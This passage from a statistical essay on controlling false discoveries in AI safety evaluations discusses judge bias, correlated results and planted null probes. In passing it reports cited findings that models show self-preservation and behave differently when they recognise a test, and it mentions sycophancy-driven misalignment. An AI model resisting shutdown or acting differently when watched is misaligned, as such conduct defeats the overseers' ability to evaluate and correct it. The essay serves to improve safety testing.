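However, models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that altering the activations of Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to make it more aware of being tested lowered its measured rate of self-preservation from 56.7% to 39.9%. Suppressing that awareness left the rate nearly unchanged. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models still misbehaved when they appeared to recognise a test, possibly because they were acting as they thought the researchers expected. With harmless twins, the harmful prompt probably looks more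 like a test, so the tilt could be in either direction.

### Judges that favour one model

A judge model can make one sign more likely than the other even when the two models being compared behave identically. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash as its judge and rescored 150 of the responses with GPT-4o. Both judges rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers as safe. For Gemini 3 Pro, the Gemini judge rated 26% of answers as safe and GPT-4o rated 18% as safe.

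If Gemini 3 Pro were the reference and the target truly failed equally often, the Gemini judge might record failure rates of 74% for the reference and 82% for the target. When their failure counts differed by five, the target would have the higher count 91% of the time. But the eight-point gap comes from a small sample and amounts to at most 12 responses.

Other evidence on favouritism is mixed. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with human ones for answers from three models and found no preference for answers from a judge's own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies that found such a preference, including one that adjusted for answer quality.

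A judge can also favour a model that makes the same mistakes it does. Kim and colleagues found that judges mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have given the same answer. As a result, each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. A safety judge that shares one model's blind spot about, say, dangerous medical advice would probably miss that model's failures more often.

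Style can also affect safety evaluations. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that surface features, particularly apologetic language, can flip judges' safety preferences by up to 98%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a model may format its refusals differently from its other answers, which can distort the scores.

In the earlier battery of 400 probes, the filter flagged 38 probes with a fair judge, about three of them falsely. Suppose instead that the judge is moderately biased and overlooks a quarter of the reference's failures but none of the target's. The filter then typically accepts differences of four or more and flags about 49 probes. About 11 of these, or 22%, are false, although the filter was set to limit false flags to 10%.

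A bad judge does not bias the signs if it is equally bad for both models. In the study by Gautam and colleagues, the weakest judge gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the transcripts that the strongest judge had marked as severe failures. Missing 44% of each model's failures would reduce power, but the null signs would remain fair.

Bias may also be worse for some hazards than for others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on unsafe advice in fields such as finance. This is a particular concern for the adaptive filter because it cannot distinguish a category in which the judge's bias makes many null signs positive from one with many real problems, so it will tend to keep the biased category's probes until late.

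### Signs that move together

The guarantee can fail even when each sign is fair, if the signs depend on each other. In the extreme case, 100 null probes all take their sign from one coin flip. Half the time, all 100 are positive, so the estimated false discovery proportion is 1/100 and the filter flags every probe. Otherwise, all are negative and it flags none. The actual false discovery proportion is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so the FDR is 0.5 at $q = 0.1$, compared with about 0.001 for independent signs.

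The bound for tilted signs does not help here. Barber and colleagues prove a similar bound, but it limits each null's chance of a positive sign *given all the other W statistics*. With a shared coin, the other 99 signs determine the last one, so $c$ is 1.

Smaller groups can also raise the FDR. Suppose the 100 probes form ten groups of ten, one coin flip sets the sign of every probe in a group, and the probes within a group have neighbouring magnitudes. If the group with the largest magnitudes comes up positive, the filter has ten positives and no negatives, which is enough to flag them. The FDR is again 0.5. With groups of five, the top two groups must both be positive, and the FDR is about 0.25. Probes that are near-copies of the same scenario could behave like this.

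Changes to the judge's instructions are one likely source of failure. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had judges score the same 200 agent transcripts under a strict policy and a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and all but one of the changes were from unsafe to safe. If an evaluator revises the policy between scoring the reference's transcripts and scoring the target's, the revision can shift scores across the whole battery in the same direction.

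Editing a policy can change verdicts even when its meaning stays the same. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly towards unsafe. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front, without changing their content, flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between reruns.

Different judges also tend to make the same mistakes. On a task unrelated to safety, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. If a model often uses a phrase that judges misread, its scores will be wrong in the same direction on many probes, whichever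 judge the evaluator picks.

The set-up around the model can also shift many results. Gringras tested a *map-reduce* arrangement, which splits a question among several copies of a model and combines their answers. On the same sycophancy items, it lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a relative shift of 35.6 points between the two models.

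Whether such a shift causes false alarms depends on the null. If the null is about the models in this set-up, the differences are real and the flags are correct. If it is about the models across many set-ups, the evaluator has sampled only one, and that single draw affects all the probes together, so their results are not independent. The same reasoning applies to system prompts and to training. A null about one trained model avoids this problem, but testing a null about the training method would require several separately trained models.

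### When nothing is random

Many evaluators use *deterministic decoding*, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. If they also run each probe once, the two models and the prompt completely determine the sign of W. Running the battery again would give the same signs, so they lack the randomness that the proof requires.

Suppose that with normal sampling both models fail each of 100 probes 10% of the time. With deterministic decoding, the target happens to fail 12 of them and the reference fails none. The estimated false discovery proportion is 1/12, or 0.083, so the filter flags all 12 at $q = 0.1$. If the null hypothesis is that both models fail equally often under normal sampling, every flag is false. Repeating each probe 50 times doesn't help, because deterministic decoding gives the same result each time and each difference of one becomes a difference of 50.

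If the null concerns the deterministic answers themselves, all 12 flags are correct. But the evaluator doesn't need a filter to find them, because listing the probes that only the target failed gives the same result.

When each model's answers are fixed, random prompts can supply the missing randomness. Suppose each probe draws its prompts at random from a large pool, and the two models fail the same share of that pool. The target alone is then as likely to fail a drawn prompt as the reference alone, so positive and negative signs are equally likely. Hand-picked prompts don't provide this randomness. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* also uses deterministic decoding, so its statistics cover only variation between questions.

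Deterministic settings may still leave some noise. Weng and colleagues ran the same judge prompts three times at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, and between 0.7% and 6.8% of the pairs of verdicts disagreed. This noise cannot replace normal sampling, because most verdicts never change.

### Copies from an estimated distribution

For activation copies, the evaluator has to estimate how each feature depends on the others. Let $P_j$ be the true distribution of feature $j$ given the other features, and $Q_j$ the estimate used to make its copy. Barber and colleagues measure the error over all the observations $i$ by

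$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j = \sum_i \log \frac{P_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; Q_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})}{Q_j(X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})\; P_j(\tilde X_{ij} \mid X_{i,-j})},$$

where $X_{i,-j}$ stands for the other features. The expected value of this sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Here it measures how easily someone with all the data could tell the feature from its copy. If the estimate is exact, the sum is zero. Otherwise,

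$$\mathrm{FDR} \le \min_{\epsilon \ge 0}\left\{ q\,e^{\epsilon} + P\!\left(\max_{j \text{ null}} \widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_j > \epsilon\right)\right\}.$$

The theorem covers the ordinary filter with the added 1 and makes no assumption about how the features affect the outcome. It requires the conditions given earlier (independent observations, copies made without looking at the outcomes, and an estimate that does not come from the data under test). It also requires that the copies would be exact if the estimate were correct, and that the true and estimated distributions allow the same values. Sparse features and their normally distributed copies don't take the same values, so the bound gives no protection there.

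The bound can also be very loose. In the audit-log scenario, suppose the evaluator believes that the approval claim matches the command line 80% of the time, but the true figure is 82%. With 800 runs, the bound for this one null feature is above 0.9, which is useless. To bring it down to about 0.14, she would need to know the true figure to within about 0.1 percentage points, which would take roughly 160,000 additional prompts.

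The actual effect is much smaller than the general bound allows. With the gap in failure rates as the importance score, the claim scores higher than its copy about 56% of the time. If every null in a larger study had the same 56% chance and the signs were independent, the FDR would be at most 13%. The general bound is much higher because it covers every W statistic, including one designed to exploit the error in the copies. Barber and colleagues prove that no bound this general could be much tighter.

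For normally distributed features, they give a rough guide to how much extra data the estimate needs. If there are $n$ scored prompts and $p$ features, each directly related to at most $s$ others, the number of unscored prompts should be much larger than $n\,s\,(\log p)^2$. With 4,096 scored prompts, 512 features and $s = 10$, this product is about 1.6 million.

### Which failures threaten which control?

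The ranking below is a judgement based on this evidence, since no study has compared the four controls on safety probes.

| Control | Greatest threat | Next | Little threat to the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written twins | Differences in format, length or wording | Test recognition, then the judge's reaction to style | A judge's preference for one model |
| Reference model | A judge that treats the two models differently | Shared shifts, then unequal test recognition | Prompt format |
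| Activation copies | A wrong estimate of the distribution | Prompts that are not independent draws | A judge's preference for one model |
| Randomised attributes | Lost runs that change the distribution | Mistakes in the random draws | Judge bias, test recognition and deterministic decoding |

Exchangeability seems most likely to fail for hand-written twins. An evaluator who writes all the pairs from the same template may introduce the same bias into every pair, and more runs will only make the resulting false differences look more certain.

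For a reference model, judge bias is a bigger concern than test recognition because it can cause false alarms whatever the null hypothesis assumes about real use. Missing randomness is a minor concern only if the evaluator samples answers normally and runs each probe several times.

Randomised attributes are the safest because they are fair by design. If a judge or the target model reacts to an attribute, that attribute affects the recorded failures, so a flag is correct. The flag can still mislead. For example, a threat to shut the model down might change its behaviour only by making the scenario look staged.

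## How can a failure of exchangeability be detected or corrected?

An evaluator can test exchangeability by comparing feature copies with their originals before anyone scores an outcome. This test doesn't work with a reference model, because a difference between its scores and the target model's may be a real effect. She can instead add comparisons in which she already knows that the null is true.

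### Telling originals from copies

If copies are exchangeable with their originals, no classifier can tell the two apart. Blain, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2024), in *When knockoffs fail*, turn this into a test:

1. Label each row of original features 0 and each row of copies 1, and mix the rows.
2. Train a classifier on some of the rows to predict the label.
3. Measure its accuracy on the rest. Accuracy clearly above 50% means that the copies are not exchangeable.

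The test was tried on 500 simulated observations of 500 features arranged on a three-dimensional grid. Of these features, 50 affected the outcome. Smoothing the values across the grid made neighbouring features more correlated. The features and their knockoff copies were normally distributed, but the copies were generated using estimated covariances.

The filter kept the FDR within its target with little smoothing, but with more smoothing the FDR rose substantially above the target and the classifier's accuracy was clearly above chance. These findings qualify the encouraging early results with estimated distributions, which came from weakly correlated features.

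Blain and colleagues also used real brain scans, with 1,556 samples of 1,000 features, and simulated the outcomes so they knew which features mattered. They tested five knockoff-based procedures on 42 combinations of datasets. With normally distributed copies, all five made too many false discoveries, and the classifier identified the copies with 95% accuracy.

A different way of making copies restored error control and lowered the classifier's accuracy to 51%. This method predicts each feature from the others with a Lasso regression, shuffles the prediction errors among the observations, and adds them back to the predictions. The full version also uses the copies already made as predictors. A faster version skips this and is not exactly valid. For two features with correlation $\rho$, it can produce copies with correlation $\rho^3$, so a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.125. In the experiments,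 the two versions gave very similar results.

This method would probably not work for the sparse activation features described earlier. A prediction plus a shuffled error is rarely exactly zero, so a classifier could still tell the copies from the originals.

### What the classifier misses

The test compares whole rows, which amounts to swapping all the features with their knockoffs at once. Exchangeability also requires that swapping only some of them leaves the joint distribution unchanged.

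In the audit-log scenario, suppose a programming error shuffles the finished copies among the 800 runs. The copies of the approval claim and the command line still match each other 80% of the time, so the table of copies looks right, but the claim's copy now matches the run's real command line only 50% of the time. When Blain and colleagues shuffled half of the pairings in a set of valid copies, the filter no longer controlled the FDR, yet the classifier's accuracy could not change.

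A second proposed check finds the best overall matching between original rows and copied rows, and reports a violation if it differs from the actual pairing. This is too strict for randomised attributes, because a fresh random draw is an exactly valid copy even though it resembles its own original no more than it resembles any other run.

A more general check would swap one feature with its copy in half of the runs, then train a classifier on all the originals and copies to identify the swapped runs. In the shuffled audit-log data, checking only whether the claim matches the command line would give 65% accuracy.

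Small errors can still go unnoticed. Suppose, as in the last section, the evaluator estimates the audit-log match rate at 80% when it is really 82%. The best classifier would then tell originals from copies correctly 51% of the time, and with 800 of each, chance alone moves the accuracy by more than a point. Yet the claim outscores its copy about 56% of the time, because W adds up the error over all 800 runs.

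### Planted nulls in proteomics

The entrapment experiments described earlier plant peptides that cannot be in the sample. Let $E$ be the number of planted peptides on the final list, $T$ the number of original ones, and $r$ the number planted per original. Wen and colleagues show that two estimates bracket the share of false discoveries, on average:

$$\frac{E}{T+E} \quad\text{(lower bound)}, \qquad \frac{E\,(1+1/r)}{T+E} \quad\text{(upper bound)}.$$

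The lower bound counts only the planted peptides as false. The upper bound treats all the original peptides as null too, and assumes that an original null is no more likely to reach the list than a planted one. An upper bound below the target level is evidence that the method works, and a lower bound above that level is evidence that it fails. The result is inconclusive if the target level lies between the two bounds.

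Suppose an evaluator adds 400 planted nulls to a battery of 400 probes, and the filter flags 38 original probes and two planted nulls. The lower bound is 2/40, or 5%, and the upper bound is 4/40, or 10%. This result barely supports the filter at $q = 0.1$, and two flagged planted nulls are too few for a firm conclusion. Wen and colleagues averaged over 100 random sets of planted peptides when they had little data.

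They also developed a tighter upper bound for designs that pair each original with one planted peptide. It counts each planted discovery once, then adds one more if its original is not on the list, or two more if its original is on the list with a lower score. In the example, the estimate would fall to 5% if the originals of both planted probes were on the list with higher scores.

Wen and colleagues checked the estimates on a sample containing only 18 known proteins. For each real peptide in the search, they added 636 castor-bean peptides, so almost any error would show up as a castor-bean peptide. Both upper-bound estimates closely matched this direct count of errors.

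Wen and colleagues used this method to test three tools for data-independent acquisition, a type of mass spectrometry, and found that none consistently controlled the FDR at a target of 1%. On one human dataset, the lower bound on the share of false discoveries in one tool's list of proteins was 6.7%. On single-cell data, another tool reported about 48% more discoveries than it would have if the estimated share of false ones had been 1%.

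Newer work uses both kinds of planted peptides. *ProjDIA* adds *E. coli* and yeast peptides to searches of human cells in one test, and adds an artificial counterpart for each real peptide in another. *Accurate de novo sequencing of the modified proteome with OmniNovo* (2025) counts a peptide as correctly identified only if it outranks 100 planted imitations.

### Planted nulls in a safety battery

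No single kind of planted null would cover all the threats to a safety battery:

| What the evaluator plants | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A second run of the reference model in the target's place | Leaks from the reference's score, or a judging policy that changed between the two models | Anything that depends on which model wrote the answer |
| Harmless requests to both models | A judge that wrongly fails one model more often | Failures that the judge overlooks |
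| Failures from both models that people have confirmed | A judge that overlooks one model's failures | Failures that people overlook too |

Proteomics has a similar problem with the first kind. Wen and colleagues report Madej and Lam's objection that planting shuffled peptides is circular when the method's controls are also shuffled peptides. They see some merit in this, but point out that the lower bound requires only that the planted peptides are absent from the sample. In a safety battery, a second run of the reference shares all the reference's peculiarities, so a clean result doesn't show how the judge treats the target.

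Harmless requests fill part of this gap, but they mostly produce ties, so the evaluator should compare total errors instead of signs. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of the target's harmless answers and 1% of the reference's. If each model answers 100 requests 50 times each, we would expect about 100 errors for the target and 50 for the reference, a difference far too large to be chance.

To check for overlooked failures, she could give the judge 50 confirmed failures from each model. The biased judge in the last section, which misses a quarter of the reference model's failures, would miss about 12 of the reference model's 50 and none of the target model's.

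### How many planted nulls are enough?

With a second run of the reference, the evaluator can count signs as well as flags. This uses every contest that does not end in a tie. If fair signs are positive half the time and biased ones are positive with probability $c$, the number of untied contests she needs is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{0.82 + 0.84\sqrt{c(1-c)}}{c - 0.5}\right)^2.$$

This gives a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the bias. To tell 0.5 from 0.6, the formula gives 153 signs. Because counts are whole numbers, about 160 is safer, with a warning at 91 or more positive signs.

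| Chance of a positive sign | Untied planted nulls needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 160 |
| 70% | about 37 |
| 80% | about 18 |

In the earlier battery of 400 probes, comparing the reference with a second run of itself would give about 140 untied contests. Only about 16 of these would have a difference of four or more failures, and the last section showed that a bias in each run tilts the signs most among large differences. To get 160 contests with differences that large, she would need about ten such comparisons, each with new runs on both sides.

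### A stricter threshold

If the evaluator knows that no null has more than a probability $c$ of a positive sign, and the signs are independent, she can restore the guarantee by counting each negative as $c/(1-c)$ expected false positives:

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1 + \text{negatives}}{\text{positives}} \le q.$$

This is the same as running the usual filter at a target of $q(1-c)/c$. Applied to the signs in the earlier 400-probe example, the correction has these effects at $q = 0.1$:

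| Highest chance of a positive null sign | Weight of each negative | Shortest possible list | Probes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 | 38 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 13 | 38 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 15 | 33 |
| 70% | 2.33 | 24 | 28 |
| 80% | 4 | 40 | 0 |

Freestone and colleagues build the same correction into RESET. With a limit of 60%, RESET counts each control win that remains after training three times instead of twice.

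A value for $c$ is harder to justify. Even if exactly 80 of 160 planted signs are positive, the true rate could be as high as 56.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). The FDR could then reach 13% at $q = 0.1$, so the evaluator would have to run the filter at about $q = 0.077$ to be reasonably sure of keeping it to 10%. The value of $c$ must also hold for the largest differences. The correction therefore works best for a small bias that remains after she has fixed its main causes.

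### When the feature distribution is only partly known

Huang and Janson (2019), in *Relaxing the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning*, show how to make exactly valid knockoff copies when the analyst knows the form of the feature distribution but not its parameters. Their method conditions on a *sufficient statistic*, a summary of the data that contains all the information about the unknown parameters. Given this summary, the distribution of the data no longer depends on those parameters, so the analyst can draw the copies without knowing them.

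In a simple version of the audit-log scenario, the evaluator shuffles the approval claims among the 400 runs with a command line, and separately among the 400 without one. Given the number of claims in each group, which together are the sufficient statistic, every arrangement within the groups is equally likely. The shuffled claims are therefore an exact knockoff copy, even if she doesn't know the true match rate. The command line serves as its own copy, so its W is zero and the filter can't flag it.

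Huang and Janson give algorithms for three larger families of distributions. The number of unknown parameters can be on the order of the number of observations times the number of features. In their simulations, the method often had almost as much power as it would if the distribution were known exactly. But the assumed family must be correct, so conditioning on a normal model would not fix knockoff copies of sparse features.

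Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial (2026), in *Semi-knockoffs*, avoid making exchangeable copies altogether. For each feature, their method works as follows:

1. Predict the feature from the other features, then predict it again from the other features and the outcome.
2. Add a randomly chosen prediction error from the data to each prediction. This gives two replacement values for the feature.
3. Put each replacement into a model that predicts the outcome. W is the model's loss with the first replacement minus its loss with the second.

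If the feature is null, the outcome does not help predict it. The two replacements then have the same distribution, and the analyst's random draws determine the sign of W. If the feature matters, the second replacement tends to be more accurate, so W tends to be positive.

The FDR guarantee is exact if the predictions in step 1 are the true averages. With estimated predictions, Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the two distributions of losses converge as the data grow, under some regularity conditions, but they only conjecture that the signs become fair. They also added an artificial null feature to breast cancer data, which had a correlation of 0.6 with the real features but no effect. Their method controlled false alarms with three kinds of model.

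### Grouping dependent probes

Grouping can help when signs are correlated, but a stricter threshold does not. *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* proves that the competition method, with the added 1, controls the FDR for peptides, but finds that control is difficult for individual spectra. One peptide can produce several spectra, which tend to share the same error. One procedure that Wen and colleagues use therefore gives each peptide the best score among its spectra and runs one competition per peptide.

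An evaluator could likewise add up each model's failures over all the near-copies of a scenario and test the scenario once. In the last section, 100 null probes whose signs moved together in groups of ten gave an FDR of 0.5. If each group is treated as one hypothesis, the filter flags something at $q = 0.1$ only when all ten signs are positive, which happens about once in 1,000 tries.

When prompts are grouped by scenario, a flag points to a scenario instead of a particular prompt. The evaluator must choose the groups before seeing the results. Grouping can't help if a single shift affects the whole battery, since everything would belong to one group.

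### Batteries enriched with failures

Unsafe answers are rare, so an evaluator studying their causes may keep every failure and only a sample of the passes. Medical researchers do the same in *case-control studies*, where the proportion of patients with a disease is far higher than in the general population. This sampling changes the distribution of the features, so copies based on the original population might seem wrong.

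Barber and Candès (2018), in *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies*, prove that the copies remain valid. Let $P$ be the original population and $Q$ the enriched sample. If selection depends only on the outcome, the features have the same distribution given the outcome in both. For a null feature $j$, then,

$$Q(X_j \mid X_{-j}, Y) = P(X_j \mid X_{-j}, Y) = P(X_j \mid X_{-j}).$$

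The right-hand side does not involve the outcome, so the null feature has the same relationship to the other features in the enriched sample as in the population. The filter needs exchangeability only for null features.

In the audit-log scenario, suppose the evaluator keeps all 50 failures and a random 50 of the 750 passes. The share of runs with a command line should rise from 50% to 64%. But the claim still appears in 80% of the runs with a command line and 20% of those without, so its copies remain correct. She can also estimate these two rates from unscored prompts.

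The result does not cover selection that depends on the features in other ways. Suppose she keeps only the prompts that an older model failed, and that model failed 20% of prompts with a claim of approval and 10% of those without. Among the remaining prompts with a command line, 89% contain the claim. Copies drawn with an 80% chance of containing the claim would be wrong, even if the claim has no effect on the new model.

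It also doesn't allow her to select probes by the target's current score when the control is a reference model. Suppose both models fail each probe in a set 6% of the time, and she keeps only the probes that the target failed at least five times in 50 runs. About 94% of the untied signs will be positive. She can select probes this way only if she then runs both models again and discards the old scores.

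### Failures that no check can reveal

An evaluator cannot tell from the real probes' signs alone whether the nulls are fair. Suppose 60 of 100 untied probes have positive signs. The batch could contain 20 real problems and 80 fair nulls, half of them positive, or it could contain no real problems and the judge could be giving each null a positive sign 60% of the time. Planted nulls can distinguish these cases only if they have the same bias as the real nulls, which the evaluator can't verify from the scores.

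The battery also cannot detect a difference between tests and real use. If the reference recognises tests and behaves better in them, it also does so in every planted run, so the planted signs remain balanced. Only data from real use could show the difference.

New runs also do not reveal the effect of a choice that every run shares, such as a single system prompt. The evaluator would have to vary the prompt to detect that effect.

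## How many unsafe behaviours can the filter find, and what does it miss?

A knockoff filter can miss most of a model's real problems even when every null sign is a fair coin flip. It does worst when the model has only a few problems, however serious they are.

### The floor of 1/q flags

The filter's estimate, (1 + negatives) / positives, can fall to $q$ only if there are at least $1/q$ positives. The filter therefore flags either no probes or at least 10 at $q = 0.1$, and either none or at least 20 at $q = 0.05$. Each remaining negative raises the minimum by another $1/q$. Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) call this the threshold phenomenon in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* and note that it applies even when several hypotheses have p-values far below the Bonferroni cutoff.

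Suppose a model has three dangerous behaviours, so blatant that their probes have the three largest W statistics, all positive. At $q = 0.1$, the filter usually can't flag anything unless the next seven probes, all null, also have positive W statistics. The chance that it flags anything is about 0.8%, and at least seven of the first ten flags would then be false.

The table gives the chance of any flag when the real problems all rank at the top, followed by a long run of nulls:

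| Real problems | q = 0.05 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | below 0.001% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.003% | 3% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.02% | 25% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A simulation in *Choosing the nominal level post-hoc with knockoffs using e-values* (Fischer and Sechidis, 2025) agrees closely with the top right entry. With three real effects among 50 features and a target of 20%, the filter flagged at least one feature in 510 of 2,000 runs, or 25.5%.

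Side information doesn't lower the floor on the number of flags, because the adaptive filter uses the same estimate. Using more reference models does lower it. With five per probe, two flags are enough at $q = 0.1$, but each contest is harder to win and the evaluator has to do five times as many reference runs.

### Conditional calibration

Luo, Fithian and Lei lower the floor by using error allowance that the ordinary filter wastes. The FDR is the sum of each null's expected share of the list. When the filter flags nothing, it uses none of its allowance of $q$.

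Their method gives each hypothesis a budget:

$$b_j = q \cdot \frac{\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ is among the remaining positives}\}}{1 + \text{remaining negatives}}.$$

The evaluator calculates each hypothesis's budget when the filter stops, or as soon as fewer than $1/q$ positives remain, since the filter can then no longer flag anything. By the same argument as in the earlier proof, the nulls' budgets add up to at most $q$ on average. Each hypothesis that the filter did not flag then gets a fallback test, with a threshold set so that, if the hypothesis is null, its expected share of the list stays within its expected budget.

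The final list always includes everything the ordinary filter flags, and the FDR is still at most $q$. In simulated drug trials with 1,000 hypotheses, ten of them real, the calibrated method found more real effects than either the ordinary filter or Benjamini–Hochberg.

The method requires more computation, and the analyst must know how the data would behave if a given hypothesis were null. This seems feasible with a reference model. If the target and reference models have equal failure rates and fail 12 times in total over 50 runs each, the chance that all 12 failures come from the target is about 0.00012. In a battery of 400 nulls with $q = 0.1$, the average budget is at most 0.00025, so a result this extreme might pass by itself. But this probability is an ordinary p-value, and avoiding p-values was one of the main reasons to use knockoffs.

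### Choosing the level after seeing the results

Fischer and Sechidis keep the filter simple and change the reported level instead. If the filter flags nothing at the planned level, their method flags all the positives that rank above the largest negative and reports the level this list supports, which is 1 divided by the number of probes flagged. In the 20-probe example that began with three pluses and a minus, it would flag the top three probes at a level of 1/3.

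If the filter does flag something, the list stays the same and the reported level is the filter's own estimate, which can be below $q$. The reordered version of that example flagged seven probes at $q = 0.2$, and the evaluator could report a level of 1/7 (about 0.14).

The proof is short. Let $\hat q$ be the reported level, $V$ the number of false flags, $R$ the number of flags and $N$ the number of remaining negatives. Then

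$$\frac{\mathrm{FDP}}{\hat q} = \frac{V}{R} \cdot \frac{R}{1+N} = \frac{V}{1+N},$$

and the earlier proof shows that this has an average of at most 1. The stopping rule uses only the counts, so the argument also covers the adaptive filter.

In the simulation with three real effects, the method flagged an average of 3.27 features in the 1,490 runs where the ordinary filter flagged none. The average reported level in those runs was 0.313. In the other 510 runs, the method reported the same features as the ordinary filter, at an average level of 0.178 instead of 0.2.

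The new guarantee limits the average *ratio* of the share of flags that are false to the reported level, so it no longer limits the FDR to $q$. When a large battery is run on a harmless model, the top sign is positive half the time, so half of such runs produce at least one flag. Half of those reports contain a single probe at a level of 1, which provides no assurance. If an evaluator decides in advance to ignore any list with a level above 1/3, a harmless model still gets a list about one time in eight.

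Rerunning Benjamini–Hochberg at increasing levels until something passes doesn't give the same guarantee. Fischer and Sechidis show that the average ratio can then be infinite.

### Two runs can give two lists

In the earlier battery of 400 probes, the filter flagged probes on which the target failed at least five more times than the reference did. Each of the 40 unsafe probes had about an 87% chance of being flagged. If the evaluator repeated the whole battery with the same cutoff, the filter would flag about nine of the 40 in one run but not the other.

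Because the filter's artificial copies are drawn at random, its selections can change between runs on the same data. In *False Discovery Proportion control for aggregated Knockoffs*, Blain, Thirion and colleagues (2023) ran the ordinary filter 50 times on one dataset of 90 genes. It selected 24 different genes in total, and none of them in more than 70% of the runs. If an evaluator keeps drawing new copies until she likes the list, the filter's guarantee on false discoveries no longer holds.

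The derandomised method of Ren and Barber combines the runs instead. With $m$ hypotheses, each run $r$ gives hypothesis $j$ the value

$$e_j^{(r)} = m \cdot \frac{\mathbf{1}\{j \text{ is flagged in run } r\}}{1 + \text{remaining negatives in run } r}.$$

These are e-values in a relaxed sense, because the nulls' values only need to sum to at most $m$ on average. Averaging over runs preserves this property, even when the runs depend on each other. The method flags the $k$ hypotheses with the highest averages, where $k$ is the largest number for which the $k$-th highest average is at least $m/(qk)$.

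If every run ends with no negatives, a hypothesis's average divided by $m$ is the share of runs that flagged it. At $q = 0.1$, a list of ten requires each hypothesis on it to be flagged in every run, while a list of 20 requires each to be flagged in at least half the runs. Ren and Barber therefore recommend running each filter at half the final target level. Any nonempty list must still contain at least $1/q$ hypotheses, because no average can exceed $m$.

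In a test on drug-resistance data covering 219 HIV mutations, the derandomised filter averaged its results across 100 sets of knockoff copies. When the whole analysis was repeated 50 times, it selected nearly every mutation either almost always or almost never. The ordinary filter made more discoveries on average, but a comparison with known resistance mutations suggested that more of them were false. In simulations, the derandomised filter lost some power when the real effects were weak.

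With a reference model, running each probe more times probably helps more than averaging, because it reduces the sampling noise itself. Averaging is more useful for artificial copies and for the coin flips in RESET.

### Misses

If 30 of 1,000 probes are unsafe and the filter has 40% power, it flags 12 of them on average and misses 18. If it also flags one safe probe, fewer than 8% of the 13 flagged probes are false flags. Among the 987 unflagged probes, 1.8% are unsafe, compared with 3% of the whole battery, so not being flagged is weak evidence that any one probe is safe.

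Power is also an average, so 40% power on 30 real problems could mean that the filter finds 12 every time, or 24 half the time and none otherwise. The second pattern is more likely near the floor.

Comparing many conditions with one shared control can cause far more misses. *Whiteout* (Li and Fithian, 2021) proves that the original, fixed-feature knockoff method can lose nearly all its power in such designs, even when Bonferroni finds nearly every real effect. Random error in the shared control affects every comparison, and the method has to add so much noise to separate them that it can't detect the real effects. Testing 100 variants of a scenario against a single baseline version is this kind of design. When the reference model gets separate runs on every probe, the comparisons don't share random error in this way.

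The evaluator can measure power by adding probes of known faults, for instance by substituting results from a model that researchers trained to misbehave. She should do this in a separate run of the filter, because the extra positives lower the estimated false discovery proportion and would let more of the original null probes through in the main run.

### Severity

The FDR counts every flag equally. Suppose a list has 20 flags, two of them false. If the two false flags concern biological weapons and have a severity weight of 100 each, while the other 18 concern rudeness and have a weight of 1 each, then the false flags make up 200/218, or 92%, of the list's total weight.

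*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that a 1% failure rate matters much more in a common category of request than in a rare one. It multiplies each category's failure rate by how often that category occurs in real use. The result measures how often users would meet a failure, but a severity weight also has to include how much harm each failure would do.

The earlier proof gives a weighted guarantee at a price. Fix a weight $w_j$ for each probe before the run, and run the filter as usual. If $N$ negatives remain when it stops, report the list only if

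$$\frac{(1+N)\,\max_j w_j}{\sum_j w_j} \le q,$$

where the maximum and the sum cover the flagged probes. The expected false share of the weight is then at most $q$, because the false flags weigh at most $V \max_j w_j$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. In the example above, with one remaining negative, the left-hand side is 0.92, so the evaluator would report nothing. At $q = 0.1$, a list that includes a grave behaviour needs a total weight at least ten times that behaviour's own.

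Missing a grave behaviour is usually worse than wrongly flagging one, so a looser level makes more sense for the gravest hazards. A separate filter run on them at $q = 0.5$ can flag as few as two probes. A large category with nothing wrong would then produce a false alarm up to 38% of the time, which may be acceptable. The 10% guarantee still covers the main list, but not the two lists combined.

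### The false share of a single report

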